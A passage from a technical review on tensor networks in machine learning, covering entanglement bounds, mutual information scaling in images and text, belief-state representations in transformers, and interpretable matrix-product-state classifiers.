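A better order of the sites would reduce the bond dimension for the pairs to 2, but for some functions no order helps. One example uses 50 bits, with each pair of bits joined with probability one half. The function is +1 if the number of joined pairs in which both bits are 1 is even, and −1 otherwise. At a cut into two groups of 25 bits, it has 2ʳ nonzero singular values, all equal, where r is the rank of the 25 by 25 table of joins across the cut, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. There are about 6 × 10¹³ ways to halve the bits, and r is almost certainly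 at least 18 for all of them. A chain therefore needs a bond dimension of at least 2¹⁸, or 262,144, whatever the order.

A neural network can compute the same function with about 630 hidden units. For each joined pair, one unit computes xᵢ + xⱼ − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The sum of these units is the number of pairs in which both bits are 1. Further layers determine whether this number is even. They subtract 1,024 and take the absolute value, then do the same with 512, 256 and so on down to 1, which leaves 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one. Each of the 11 absolute values takes two units.

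Low entanglement, with a well-behaved tail, is thus enough for a short description as a chain, but a function with high entanglement can still have a short description as a neural network. Sharir, Shashua and Carleo (2021) proved in *Neural tensor contractions and the expressive power of deep neural quantum states* that neural networks can efficiently imitate any tensor network that is practical to compute with, including every matrix product state. They also proved that some states that small neural networks can represent have no efficient representation as a matrix product state or PEPS.

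The extra power usually makes exact calculation harder. With a matrix product state, one can compute correlations exactly by summing over all arrangements site by site. With most neural networks, it's easy to compute one amplitude but not the sum over all 2ⁿ of them, so physicists estimate energies and correlations from random samples.

These results describe the most entangled function a network can compute with some choice of weights, so they don't show that training produces highly entangled functions. With other weights, the same network computes a constant. Functions that depend on whether a large count is even or odd are also known to be hard for networks to learn, so ordinary training would probably not find the 630-unit network. The function a trained network computes depends on its data as well as its capacity.

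### When does data suit a local network?

Alexander and colleagues connect the two with a theorem about tree-shaped networks, which combine neighbouring features first. The theorem covers problems with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. As described earlier, they build a tensor D from the data by averaging the label times the product of the feature vectors. If the network's tensor W has norm at most one, the training loss is 1 − ⟨D, W⟩, where ⟨D, W⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The best W points in the same direction as D, so the lowest loss a tree network can reach depends on how closely a tree can approximate D.

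The relevant cuts separate one half, quarter, eighth and so on of the features from all the others. Let R be the number of channels in each layer, N the number of features and ε the distance between D and the best W after scaling both to norm one. Alexander and colleagues prove two statements:

- If the entropy at any of these cuts exceeds ln R + 2ε ln m + 2√(2ε), where m is the smaller dimension of the matrix at that cut, no such network gets within ε.
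- If the entropy at every one of these cuts is at most ε² ln R / (8N − 12), some such network does.

They summarise this as an "if and only if", but the two conditions are very far apart. For 2,048 two-valued features, R = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the first applies to the middle cut only if the entropy is above about 150, while the second requires an entropy below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at every cut. Neither applies to values in between. Alexander and colleagues show that the second condition has to approach zero along with ε, because a tensor can have almost no entropy and still have nearly the maximum rank. As in Schuch and colleagues' counterexample, the problem is the singular values after the largest R. If these are known to be small, the entropy can be as high as about ln R.

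The theorem is also about the loss, not accuracy. Suppose there are 32 random bits and the label depends only on the first. Bits 2 to 16 are copies of bits 17 to 31, so 15 pairs of equal bits cross the middle cut. These correlations have nothing to do with the label, but they give D an entropy of 15 log 2 ≈ 10.4 at that cut. A network with 100 channels can't exceed 4.6, so it can't come close to D. Yet a network that uses only the first bit classifies every example correctly, and its function has separation rank one.

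Something similar seems to happen with real images. In *Entanglement and Tensor Networks for Supervised Image Classification*, Martyn, Vidal and colleagues (2020) added up the product states of training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sum was far too entangled for the kind of tensor network that others had trained to classify the digits, so those classifiers must have learned something other than this sum. In the same paper, models with entanglement only inside blocks of 2 by 2 pixels classified 99.97% of the training images correctly, but did worse than other methods on new images.

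The same group found a way to compute the entropy without writing out the exponentially large matrix. A tensor built from M examples is a sum of M product states, so its entropy can be computed from two M by M tables of overlaps between examples. Alexander and colleagues use this method and prove that the tensor from a large enough sample is close to the true D. But in the 32-bit example, their bound requires about 390 million examples for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, because the norm of D is so small.

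Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. In a variant of the spoken-word experiment described earlier, they made versions of the data with increasing numbers of random swaps between pairs of sound samples, and trained the same three kinds of network on each version. With more swaps, the average entropy rose and all three models became less accurate. This fits the theory, but swapping samples also destroys every other local pattern in the sound.

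Tables of data have no natural order to destroy, but Alexander and colleagues' reordering method raised the average accuracy of all three models on each of three standard datasets:

| Test accuracy, random order → reordered | dna | semeion | isolet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 82.5% → 91.2% | 77.7% → 80.0% | 91.0% → 92.5% |
| S4 | 86.4% → 89.1% | 82.5% → 89.7% | 92.3% → 93.4% |
| Local attention | 79.2% → 85.7% | 60.9% → 78.0% | 82.0% → 89.0% |
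| XGBoost, for comparison | 96% | 91% | 95.2% |

A good column order helps networks that depend on order, but XGBoost still did best on all three datasets. It combines many decision trees and ignores the order of the columns.

### Information shared across an image

Mutual information, used earlier to find a good order for the sites of a chain, also measures how strongly two large parts of the data depend on each other, without labels or feature vectors. I(X; Y) is the average amount by which knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other, with uncertainty measured by Shannon entropy. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

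Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, estimated how the mutual information between a region of an image and the rest grows with the region's size, and found growth close to an area law. Convy, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information scaling for tensor network machine learning*, found clear evidence of an area law in Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs. These results favour a grid of tensors over a chain, because a chain's bond dimension would have to grow exponentially with the image's width, as it does for a grid of spins.

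In *Tensor network to learn the wave function of data*, Dymarsky and Pavlenko (2022) trained a tensor network to represent the set of all images that could pass for a given MNIST digit. They estimated that there are about 2⁷² black-and-white versions of the digit 3. At any cut, a table with a 1 for each of these images and zeros elsewhere has rank at most 2⁷², so its entropy is at most 72 log 2 ≈ 50. That is small compared with what hundreds of pixels allow, but a bond dimension of e⁵⁰ is far too large to use, so this bound alone doesn't show that the set is compressible.

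### Information shared across a text

For text, the obvious chain has one site per token. Suppose it stores the probabilities themselves. If x is the text before a cut and y the text after it, p(x, y) is a matrix of rank at most χ, and

I(X; Y) ≤ log Σ p(x, y)² / (p(x) p(y)) ≤ log χ

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. In the second, the sum equals the sum of the squared singular values of the matrix with entries p(x, y) / √(p(x) p(y)). At most χ of these singular values are non-zero and none is greater than 1, so the sum is at most χ. In a hidden Markov model, which is a chain of this kind, the limit holds because the hidden state is the only link between past and future and has χ possible values. Born machines, whose probabilities are squared amplitudes, have the same limit by Holevo's theorem from quantum information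 theory.

In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information the first and second parts of a text share, using LLaMA 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. They computed the probability of the second part with and without the first part as context, and averaged the logarithm of the ratio over many texts. For a second estimate, they compared the true second part with second parts taken from other texts. On Wikipedia and a collection of books from before 1919, both estimates grew as a power of the text length L over thousands of tokens.

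For splits into unequal parts, the fitted exponents lie between about 0.6 and 0.83, depending on the texts, the split and the method. At 1,000 tokens, the fits all give roughly 500 nats, so a chain would need a bond dimension of about e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷. Each doubling of the text's length would multiply the logarithm of that number by 1.5 to 1.8. Text is therefore less entangled than a volume law would imply, but still far too entangled for a chain to represent the whole distribution.

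The exact exponent is uncertain because the estimate depends on how well the language model predicts text. Two other models, DeepSeek V3 and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, gave lower values for long texts. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues think that model error makes their own exponents too low as well, since predicting a continuation from a long context is harder than predicting it from none. The books and articles were also probably in the model's training data, and memorised passages could distort the result. Earlier estimates of the exponent range from about 0.5, for texts of up to 100 characters, to 0.95 for millions of tokens. Lu and colleagues got 0.82 for short texts, but some of their estimates fell when the second part became longer, which is impossible for true mutual information. All of these studies found that mutual information grows as some power of the text's length.

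This contradicts an older idea that text resembles a physical system at a phase transition. The idea is based on the mutual information between pairs of tokens, which falls off as a power of the distance between them, as correlations do in a critical system. Levine and colleagues also took the success of deep recurrent networks as a hint that text has this structure. But in a critical chain, the information shared by two blocks grows only logarithmically with their length. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues constructed two families of random sequences with the same power-law decay between pairs, but the information between blocks grows as a power of the length in one family and only as its logarithm in the other. A simpler example is the GHZ state with probabilities in place of amplitudes, which corresponds to a text that repeats one randomly chosen token for ever. Any two tokens in this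 text share the maximum information at any distance, but two blocks share no more than two neighbouring tokens do.

Neural networks also have to carry this information from the earlier text to the later text. If the network's memory of the earlier text consists of dim(z) numbers, and V is the size of the vocabulary, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues prove that

I ≤ C dim(z) + log V

With 16 bits per number, C is 16 log 2, or about 11, so about 45 numbers are in principle enough for 500 nats. A matrix product state would need a vector of 10²¹⁷ numbers at the bond, because the probabilities of the later text have to be a linear function of that vector. A network can use its memory in non-linear ways, so different combinations of the same few numbers can represent a vast number of different pasts.

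A transformer stores new numbers for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Mamba, a more recent type of recurrent network, has a memory of fixed size, so by this bound it must eventually fall behind unless the model grows too. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues compared Mamba with GPT-2 on texts of 4,096 tokens. GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million predicted the early tokens about equally well, but GPT-2 predicted later ones better. A GPT-2 with 355 million parameters was worse than a Mamba with 790 million on early tokens but had caught up by the end of the text.

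The pattern is consistent with the theory, but the bound itself is probably not why Mamba falls behind. In its standard configuration, the smallest Mamba has about 590,000 numbers in its memory, which could in principle hold several million nats. The fits suggest that two parts of a 4,096-token text share only 1,200 to 1,700 nats. A more likely cause is that it is hard to learn what to store and how to retrieve it.

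## Do networks trained on sequences learn the internal states of a matrix product state?

Text as a whole is far too entangled to fit into a matrix product state, but some simpler sequences fit exactly. The best-known examples come from hidden Markov models. Since 2024, researchers have trained small transformers on such sequences and found vectors inside the transformers that closely match those on the bonds of the matrix product state.

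### A hidden Markov model is a chain

A hidden Markov model has m hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For each symbol x, let T(x) be the m by m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a model in state i emits x and moves to state j. The probability of a whole sequence is then

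P(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = η₀ T(x₁) T(x₂) ⋯ T(x_L) 1

The row vector η₀ contains the probability of starting in each state. The 1 at the end is a column of m ones, which sums over the possible final states. This is the formula for a matrix product state, with symbols in place of spins and the hidden state as the bond index, so the bond dimension is m. The entries are probabilities instead of a wave function's amplitudes, and every site has the same matrices.

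Glasser, Sweke and colleagues (2019), in *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling*, show that the correspondence works in both directions if no entry in the chain is negative. Such a chain with bond dimension r always has an equivalent hidden Markov model, which needs only r hidden states if the symbol can depend on both the old state and the new one, as it does here. This condition on the entries matters. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) warns against calling a matrix product operator a "matrix-valued Markov chain", because its entries are generally not probabilities and need not add up to one.

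For an example with two hidden states, suppose that someone repeatedly tosses one of two coins. Coin A is fair, and coin B lands heads 90% of the time. After each toss there is a 10% chance that the person secretly swaps coins. With coin A first, T(heads) has the rows (0.45, 0.05) and (0.09, 0.81), and T(tails) has the rows (0.45, 0.05) and (0.01, 0.09). If both coins are equally likely at the start, multiplying from left to right gives:

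| Tosses so far | Vector on the bond | Sum of its entries | Belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Heads | (0.27, 0.43) | 0.70 | (0.39, 0.61) |
| Heads, heads | (0.160, 0.362) | 0.522 | (0.31, 0.69) |
| Heads, heads, tails | (0.076, 0.041) | 0.116 | (0.65, 0.35) |

The sum is the probability of the tosses so far, so heads, heads, tails has a probability of about 11.6%. Dividing the vector by its sum gives the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed. After the third toss, coin A is in use with a probability of 65%, and the next toss lands heads with a probability of 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.9, or about 64%. In general, a new symbol x changes the belief state η to

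η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

An observer who knows the belief state can forget the past tosses, because two histories with the same belief state give the same probabilities for every future sequence of tosses. The entries of a belief state add up to one, so only m − 1 of them are independent.

The chain's gauge freedom still applies, so the hidden states are not unique. If X is an invertible matrix whose rows each add up to one, the matrices X⁻¹T(x)X and the starting vector η₀X give the same probabilities. If X has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1), the new matrices have no negative entries either. They describe a person whose first coin lands heads about 46% of the time and who swaps it more often after tails than after heads. No number of tosses could distinguish this model from the original. However, the belief states of the two models differ only by the linear map X, so a researcher who looks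 for belief states in a network while allowing for an arbitrary linear map will find both or neither.

### Finding the belief state in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in this way in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Their theory comes from computational mechanics, a field that grew out of the study of chaotic systems. Papers on belief states generally use the terms of this field rather than those of tensor networks, and the link to matrix product states depends on the formula above.

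They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step the state stays the same with probability 1 − 2x and moves to each of the other two with probability x. The new state emits its own symbol with probability α and each of the other two with probability (1 − α)/2. A belief over the three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 sequences can produce form a fractal in that triangle.

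For every input sequence, Shai and colleagues computed the correct belief state b and recorded the activations a, a vector of 64 numbers. They then fitted a linear probe, using linear regression to find the W and c that make Wa + c as close as possible to b. With the probe, they found a plane in the residual stream on which the activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a probe fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

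This doesn't show that the network tracks the hidden state, because in Mess3 the belief state is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, which the network has to compute anyway. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different ones for later bits. The layers together represented the full belief state, but the final layer alone did not. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variance in the distances between their representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-bit predictions. So the network kept information that is useful only for predicting later bits.

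### How attention computes it

The formula for the belief state multiplies matrices one after another, while an attention layer adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a single-layer transformer deals with this difference. Let π be the long-run probabilities of the hidden states. With separate contributions, the best attention can do is calculate how each earlier symbol would shift the belief away from π on its own, and add up these shifts.

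The effect of an old symbol fades as the hidden state changes. The matrix T = T(x₁) + T(x₂) + …, summed over all possible symbols, describes how the hidden state changes when nobody sees the symbols. It plays the same role as the transfer matrix of a magnet. For Mess3, its largest eigenvalue is 1 and the other two are 1 − 3x, so a symbol n steps back should have a weight proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.15, each further step back multiplies the weight by 0.55. The trained attention patterns closely followed this rule.

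The resulting sum is a different fractal from the correct one. The layer after attention, which works on each position separately, warps it into approximately the right shape. Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when x is greater than 1/3. The eigenvalue is then negative, so the shifts should alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. The single-head model did perform worse. With two heads, one supplied the positive terms and the other the negative ones. The formula for the first fractal fits best when α is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the fit gets gradually worse outside this range.

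In tensor-network terms, this transformer computes roughly the right vector on each bond without multiplying the chain's matrices. The matrices T(x) do not appear in its weights as separate, successive steps.

### Chains with negative entries

Some sequences have a short chain but no finite hidden Markov model, because the chain needs negative entries. Its matrices still give every sequence a valid probability, but the numbers on the bond are no longer probabilities. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on two such processes as well as on Mess3. Repeated measurements on a single qubit (a two-level quantum system) can generate the first, Bloch Walk, but no finite-dimensional quantum system can generate the second, Moon. The training data for all three processes are ordinary strings of symbols,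 and each process has a chain with a bond dimension of three.

Riechers and colleagues fitted linear probes to transformers and to LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. They compared the angles between belief vectors in the network with the correct angles, and R² was between 0.99 and 1 for all three processes. The beliefs of an ordinary hidden Markov model that remembers only the last three symbols fit worse, with an R² of 0.42 to 0.56 on Bloch Walk and 0.36 on Moon. Networks with random weights also gave poor fits.

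The alternative has many more dimensions, which makes it harder to fit, so the comparison doesn't rule out every classical description. But it supports the tensor-network reading in one respect, because for Bloch Walk and Moon the network's vectors correspond to the bond of the shortest chain, even though no finite list of hidden states underlies it. The bond index of that chain has no obvious meaning.

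### Many parts, few dimensions

A belief state needs m − 1 dimensions, which soon becomes impractical if the hidden state has several parts. Five parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states. If the parts are independent, though, it is enough to store a separate belief about each one. For k parts with m states each, the number of dimensions is then

k(m − 1) instead of mᵏ − 1

For five parts with three states, this is 10 instead of 242.

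Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give the exact condition for this to work. Every symbol's matrix must be a product of one matrix per part:

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ Tₖ(x)

If the joint belief is a product of separate beliefs before such an update, it is also a product afterwards, so storing the separate beliefs loses no information. The joint belief then has the same form as a product state, except that its factors are parts of a single bond instead of sites along the chain. The parts may even influence one another, as long as they are independent given the observed symbols.

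To test whether transformers use this, they ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side and merged their outputs at each step into a single token. Each Mess3 process has three symbols and each Bloch Walk has four, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. Nothing in the data indicates that each token stands for a combination of five symbols. The main model had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream. Larger models with 480-dimensional residual streams, which had ample room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

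Linear probes recovered all five beliefs. To find out how the model stored them, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. The correct joint beliefs would need 135 by this measure. The model started at about 100 and ended at 11, close to the 10 expected for separate storage. They also varied one part at a time while keeping the other four fixed. The dimensions used by each part added up to 14, and all five together used 12, so the parts occupied almost separate directions. The separation was already visible in the table of token vectors, before the first layer. Recurrent networks behaved similarly, though less clearly as they got wider.

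This form of storage should suit a transformer. If the parts are independent, the log-probability of a token is a sum with one term per part, and a transformer's last step computes log-probabilities (up to a constant) by adding contributions from different directions. The result is still remarkable, because the model had to learn the five parts from the statistics of the tokens alone.

### When the parts are not independent

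Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues then removed the independence by replacing each token, with probability ε, by one chosen at random. An observer doesn't know which tokens were replaced. If a token looks implausible for one part, it was probably replaced, so it also gives little information about the other four. The beliefs about different parts therefore become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. Each symbol's matrix is now a sum of two products, one for an original token and one for a replacement, so each further token can double the number of terms in the joint belief.

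The models did so anyway at first. Their representations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. They stayed that size when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded and the models predicted better. The paper interprets this as a built-in bias toward splitting the world into parts. Another possible explanation is that the separate beliefs account for most of the achievable improvement, and training picks up the largest improvements first. The 95% threshold could also hide correlations that contribute little to the variance.

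*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that react to each other. Each agent is a small machine with a hidden memory, whose output depends on what it receives. If an observer sees everything the agents exchange, the matrices are again products, and the belief splits into one part per agent even though the agents influence one another. For two agents, linear probes found both beliefs with R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the stored belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence moved the model's prediction about 98% of the way to the correct one for the new belief. Ehrlich and colleagues note that this didn't work for every process.

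In another experiment, up to five agents passed messages along as in the game of telephone. Separate beliefs need eight dimensions per agent, or 8N for N agents, while a joint belief needs 9ᴺ − 1. For five agents, separate beliefs need 40 dimensions and a joint belief needs 59,048. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions the transformers used for 95% of the variance differed by at most one from the number for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed up to eleven times as many dimensions for the same share of the variance.

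Hiding one agent's outputs makes the sequence simpler but the problem harder. The observer has to sum over every output the hidden agent might have produced, and a sum of products is usually not a product. In one set of processes, this raised the dimension of the ideal belief from 8 to about 22. The transformers used 16 dimensions on average when they saw both agents' outputs and 27 when one agent's were hidden, more than necessary in both cases. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two interacting agents, so we learn little from the mere existence of such a description. It saves dimensions only if the agents' memories are small.

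Storing beliefs about independent parts separately suggests how a network could handle text despite the enormous bond dimension that text needs. The previous section's estimate of 500 nats between two halves of a text implied about 10²¹⁷ hidden states. About 456 independent parts with three states each have that many combinations, but separate beliefs about them need only 912 dimensions. Current language models have thousands of dimensions per position. However, this calculation assumes that the hidden variables of language are independent given the text, which is doubtful for variables such as topic, tone and the writer's intentions.

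### Pre-trained language models

The networks discussed so far were small and were trained only on artificial sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave sequences from 40 hidden Markov models to six existing language models with up to 9 billion parameters, without training them further. A typical input was a string of 20,000 letters that looked like F Q V F Q. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

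Linear probes found the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the language model and the process. A probe with thousands of inputs and only 1,000 training examples can find patterns that mean little, so controls matter. Shuffled and random beliefs gave an R² close to zero. For two of the four families of processes, the activations also contained more information about the belief state than the next-letter probabilities could explain. As a third control, Balcells and colleagues gave the models sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, and tried to read off the beliefs that the full process would have assigned to the last few letters. This worked surprisingly well in three of the four families, though usually less well than with the real sequences. A model can therefore produce a high R² without tracking the hidden state over long stretches.

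They also changed the activations directly. Replacing the belief at the last ten positions with one from another sequence moved the model's prediction towards what the new belief implies, and a random belief had no such effect. This shows that the models use these directions, but the belief includes the probabilities of the next letter, which may be the only part that affects the prediction. Balcells and colleagues had also selected the processes partly because language models can predict them well.

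Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, had reached a more sceptical conclusion in July. They compared the predictions of 12 language models on 75 hidden Markov models with those of several known algorithms, then examined the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. For one process with three states, they could read the belief state almost perfectly from the second layer onwards. But for a slowly changing process, replacing the activations in the first few layers had no effect on the prediction, even though the belief was readable there. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable but no replacement worked.

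Dai and colleagues also tested simpler algorithms. The one whose internal quantities had the strongest effect on the model's output looks only at a short window of recent symbols and learns from the sequence how to weight them. They conclude that language models use approximations of this kind rather than the optimal step-by-step updates. One weakness of this comparison is that, for the window algorithm, they replaced its prediction for the next symbol, which is closer to the model's output than a belief about hidden states is.

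The two accounts differ little for most of these processes, because old symbols soon stop mattering and a belief based on a short window is almost the same as the exact one. In Piotrowski and colleagues' transformer with x = 0.15, a symbol eight steps back has less than 1% of the weight of the latest one. Balcells and colleagues' own results also suggest short windows, because Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an ideal observer who remembers only the last three to five letters. Slowly changing processes are a better test, because a short window loses a lot of information there. Dai and colleagues' evidence for the window is strongest for those processes, so the language models probably compute something like a truncated version of the vector on the bond.

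### Natural text

With ordinary text, nobody knows the correct hidden states, so a probe can't be trained to predict them. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead searched for the shapes that beliefs would make, using a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as sums of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, he found 13 groups of directions whose activity roughly filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs over three or four states would.

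Several unrelated features can also fill a triangle between them. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicts the next token better than the best single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of the test. He then tried to change the model's output by pushing the activations towards a corner, but for most groups this worked no better than it did for random ones. Only one group did well on both tests. It seems to distinguish first, second and third person, though the second-person corner was hard to identify. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

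Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, supplied the missing target by adding a hidden variable to realistic text. While Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, he pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions at every token. The direction followed a Markov chain on a ring, staying the same for about 20 tokens on average before moving to one of its two neighbours. Because he knew both the chain and the writing model, he could compute the ideal belief about the current direction. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents.

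A linear probe on this model reached an R² of 0.49, much lower than in the artificial languages. It identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. The average activations for the eight directions also formed a faint ring, and the correct order fitted it better than any of the other 2,519 orders. But a second model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit comes from recognising the direction in recent words. Jerpelea attributes only the remaining 0.08 to the model having learned how one hidden state leads to the next, which is what the chain's matrices describe.

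## What can be read from a matrix product state trained on data or fitted to a network?

Researchers can train a matrix product state directly on data or build one that imitates a trained neural network. In both cases, they can find the bond vectors without a probe and calculate the matrix product state's entropies, correlations and conditional probabilities by multiplying small matrices.

### A chain that classifies images

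In 2016, Edwin Stoudenmire and David Schwab trained a matrix product state to recognise handwritten digits. Their method first turns the brightness x of each pixel, a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), into a vector with two entries:

φ(x) = (cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2))

A black pixel becomes (1, 0), a white one (0, 1), and greys lie in between. The image is a product state with one two-valued site per pixel. As in the networks with product pooling, multiplying this state by a weight tensor W and summing over the shared indices gives a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. For images of 14 by 14 pixels, W has 2¹⁹⁶ entries per class, or about 10⁵⁹, so Stoudenmire and Schwab stored it as a chain of tensors, one of which has an extra index for the class label.

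Training works much like DMRG, but each step reduces the squared error on the training images instead of the energy. The SVD at each step determines how many values the bond keeps, so the bond dimension can grow where the data require it. The classifier got about 5% of the test images wrong with at most 10 values per bond, and just under 1% wrong with 120.

### Entropy as a measure of importance

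The simplest quantity to read from such a model is the entanglement entropy between one site and the rest. For a two-valued site, it lies between zero and log 2. Liu and colleagues used it in 2021 to rank the pixels of MNIST images. When they kept only the top tenth, test accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Araz and Spannowsky also used entropy to reduce the size of their top-quark classifier and the number of inputs without losing performance.

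So entropy can help select inputs, but MNIST is an easy test because pixels near the border are almost always black and neighbouring pixels contain much the same information.

Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús (2024), in *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, read more from a chain trained on computer logs. All three work at Multiverse Computing. A security company gave them records of 674,704 events, 1,007 of which belonged to reported attacks. Each event has 23 features, such as the user and the program that started the process. They trained a Born machine on the earliest 70% of the harmless events and flagged any later event to which it gave a low probability. On average it flagged 83.5% of the attack events and 1.39% of the harmless ones. Attacks are so rare that about three in four alarms would still be false at these rates. (The paper also gives a precision of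 92.3%, which is hard to reconcile with them.)

A chain like this lets us compute conditional probabilities exactly. For example, if feature 21 has the value 0, the probability of the most common value of feature 1 rises from 0.54 to 0.78. This is an advantage over many neural networks, which offer no direct way to compute such probabilities.

Entropy did less well as a guide to importance. Feature 2, the path of the parent process, has an entropy below 0.2, so it is nearly independent of the other features. Yet the model gives its value an average probability of 0.87 in harmless events and 0.03 in attacks, and Aizpurua and colleagues list it among the most useful features for spotting attacks. Entropy measures how much a feature depends on the others, but a feature can be very informative on its own.

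To explain a single alarm, they multiply the separate probabilities of the event's feature values and look for the lowest ones. This product equals the model's probability only if the features are independent, in which case a bond dimension of 1 would be enough, but they used about 120. Suppose two binary features always agree and each is 0 half the time. An event in which they differ is impossible, but each value on its own has a probability of ½, so neither looks suspicious. Multiplying the conditional probability of each feature value given the features before it, which a matrix product state also provides, would avoid this problem, but which features look suspicious would then depend on their order.

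### Brain scans and delayed generalisation

Pomarico, Magnifico and colleagues (2026), in *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks*, applied the classifier to brain scans of 383 people, about a third with schizophrenia, a third with bipolar disorder and a third healthy. For each disorder, a standard algorithm picked 30 measurements of grey matter, and the chain learned to separate patients from healthy people. Over 15 random splits of the data, its median accuracy was 67% for schizophrenia and 65% for bipolar disorder, compared with 71% and 59% for XGBoost. The chain's figures come from its best sweep, so they overstate its accuracy if the test data were used to choose that sweep.

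The single-site entropies were high and nearly the same for all the brain regions examined. Pomarico and colleagues take this to confirm that all the selected regions matter to the model. They also stress that the entropies varied less from split to split than Shapley values, a common measure of each input's contribution to a prediction. But nearly equal entropies can't be used to rank the regions, and a random state also has almost maximal entropy at every site. The Shapley values came from a different model, XGBoost, so the comparison mixes differences between the measures and between the models.

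They learned more from correlations between pairs of sites, which they drew as a network of brain regions. Its hubs included the insula, parts of the frontal lobe and Heschl's gyrus, which processes sound. Earlier studies had linked all of these to the two disorders. They caution that the network's links describe interactions inside the classifier and are not direct evidence of connections in the brain. One of their main findings is that the five regions that matter consistently for bipolar disorder are among the twelve for schizophrenia. This finding comes from the algorithm that selected the measurements before they were fed into the chain.

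Entropy may be more useful for following training. Some models fit their training data early but only much later start to get new examples right, a delay known as grokking. *Grokking as an Entanglement Transition in Tensor Network Machine Learning* (2025) linked this late improvement to a sharp change in the entanglement of a matrix product state. Pomarico and colleagues saw something similar in chains that began as random states with volume-law entropy. The entropy collapsed at about the time that test performance stabilised, after roughly 60 to 110 sweeps for schizophrenia and 120 to 170 for bipolar disorder.

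Because the chains started from random tensors, their entropy was bound to start high. A chain of 30 sites with a bond dimension of 400 can also have up to about 4.4 million parameters, and each chain was trained on data from only about 200 people. The drop in entropy shows that training eventually produced something simpler than the starting point, and roughly when, but it doesn't show what the chains learned.

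### Same entropy, different function

Take two pixels that are either black (0) or white (1). One function outputs 1 if they match and 0 if they differ, and another does the reverse. Their tables are

(1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), (1, 0)

and both have an entropy of log 2. Swapping black and white at any pixel of a larger image also leaves every entropy unchanged. Even a complete list of entropies therefore cannot distinguish a function that detects matches from one that detects differences.

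The entropy of a single function also depends on how the pixels are encoded. Stoudenmire and Schwab's encoding gives the matching function an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. Another common choice turns brightness x into the vector (1, x). The matching function is then

1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2x₁x₂

Its coefficients form a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), whose entropy is only about 0.10, although the function gives the same outputs as before. Changing the encoding multiplies each site's index by an invertible matrix, which can't change the rank. The singular values do change, because this invertible matrix doesn't preserve lengths and angles.

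Some of the entropy may be unrelated to the data. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, its vector is always (1, 0). Training then never constrains the entries of W that apply when that pixel is white, but those entries still count towards the entropy. The order of the pixels can also change the entropies, even those of single sites, because with a limited bond dimension it influences which W the chain can learn.

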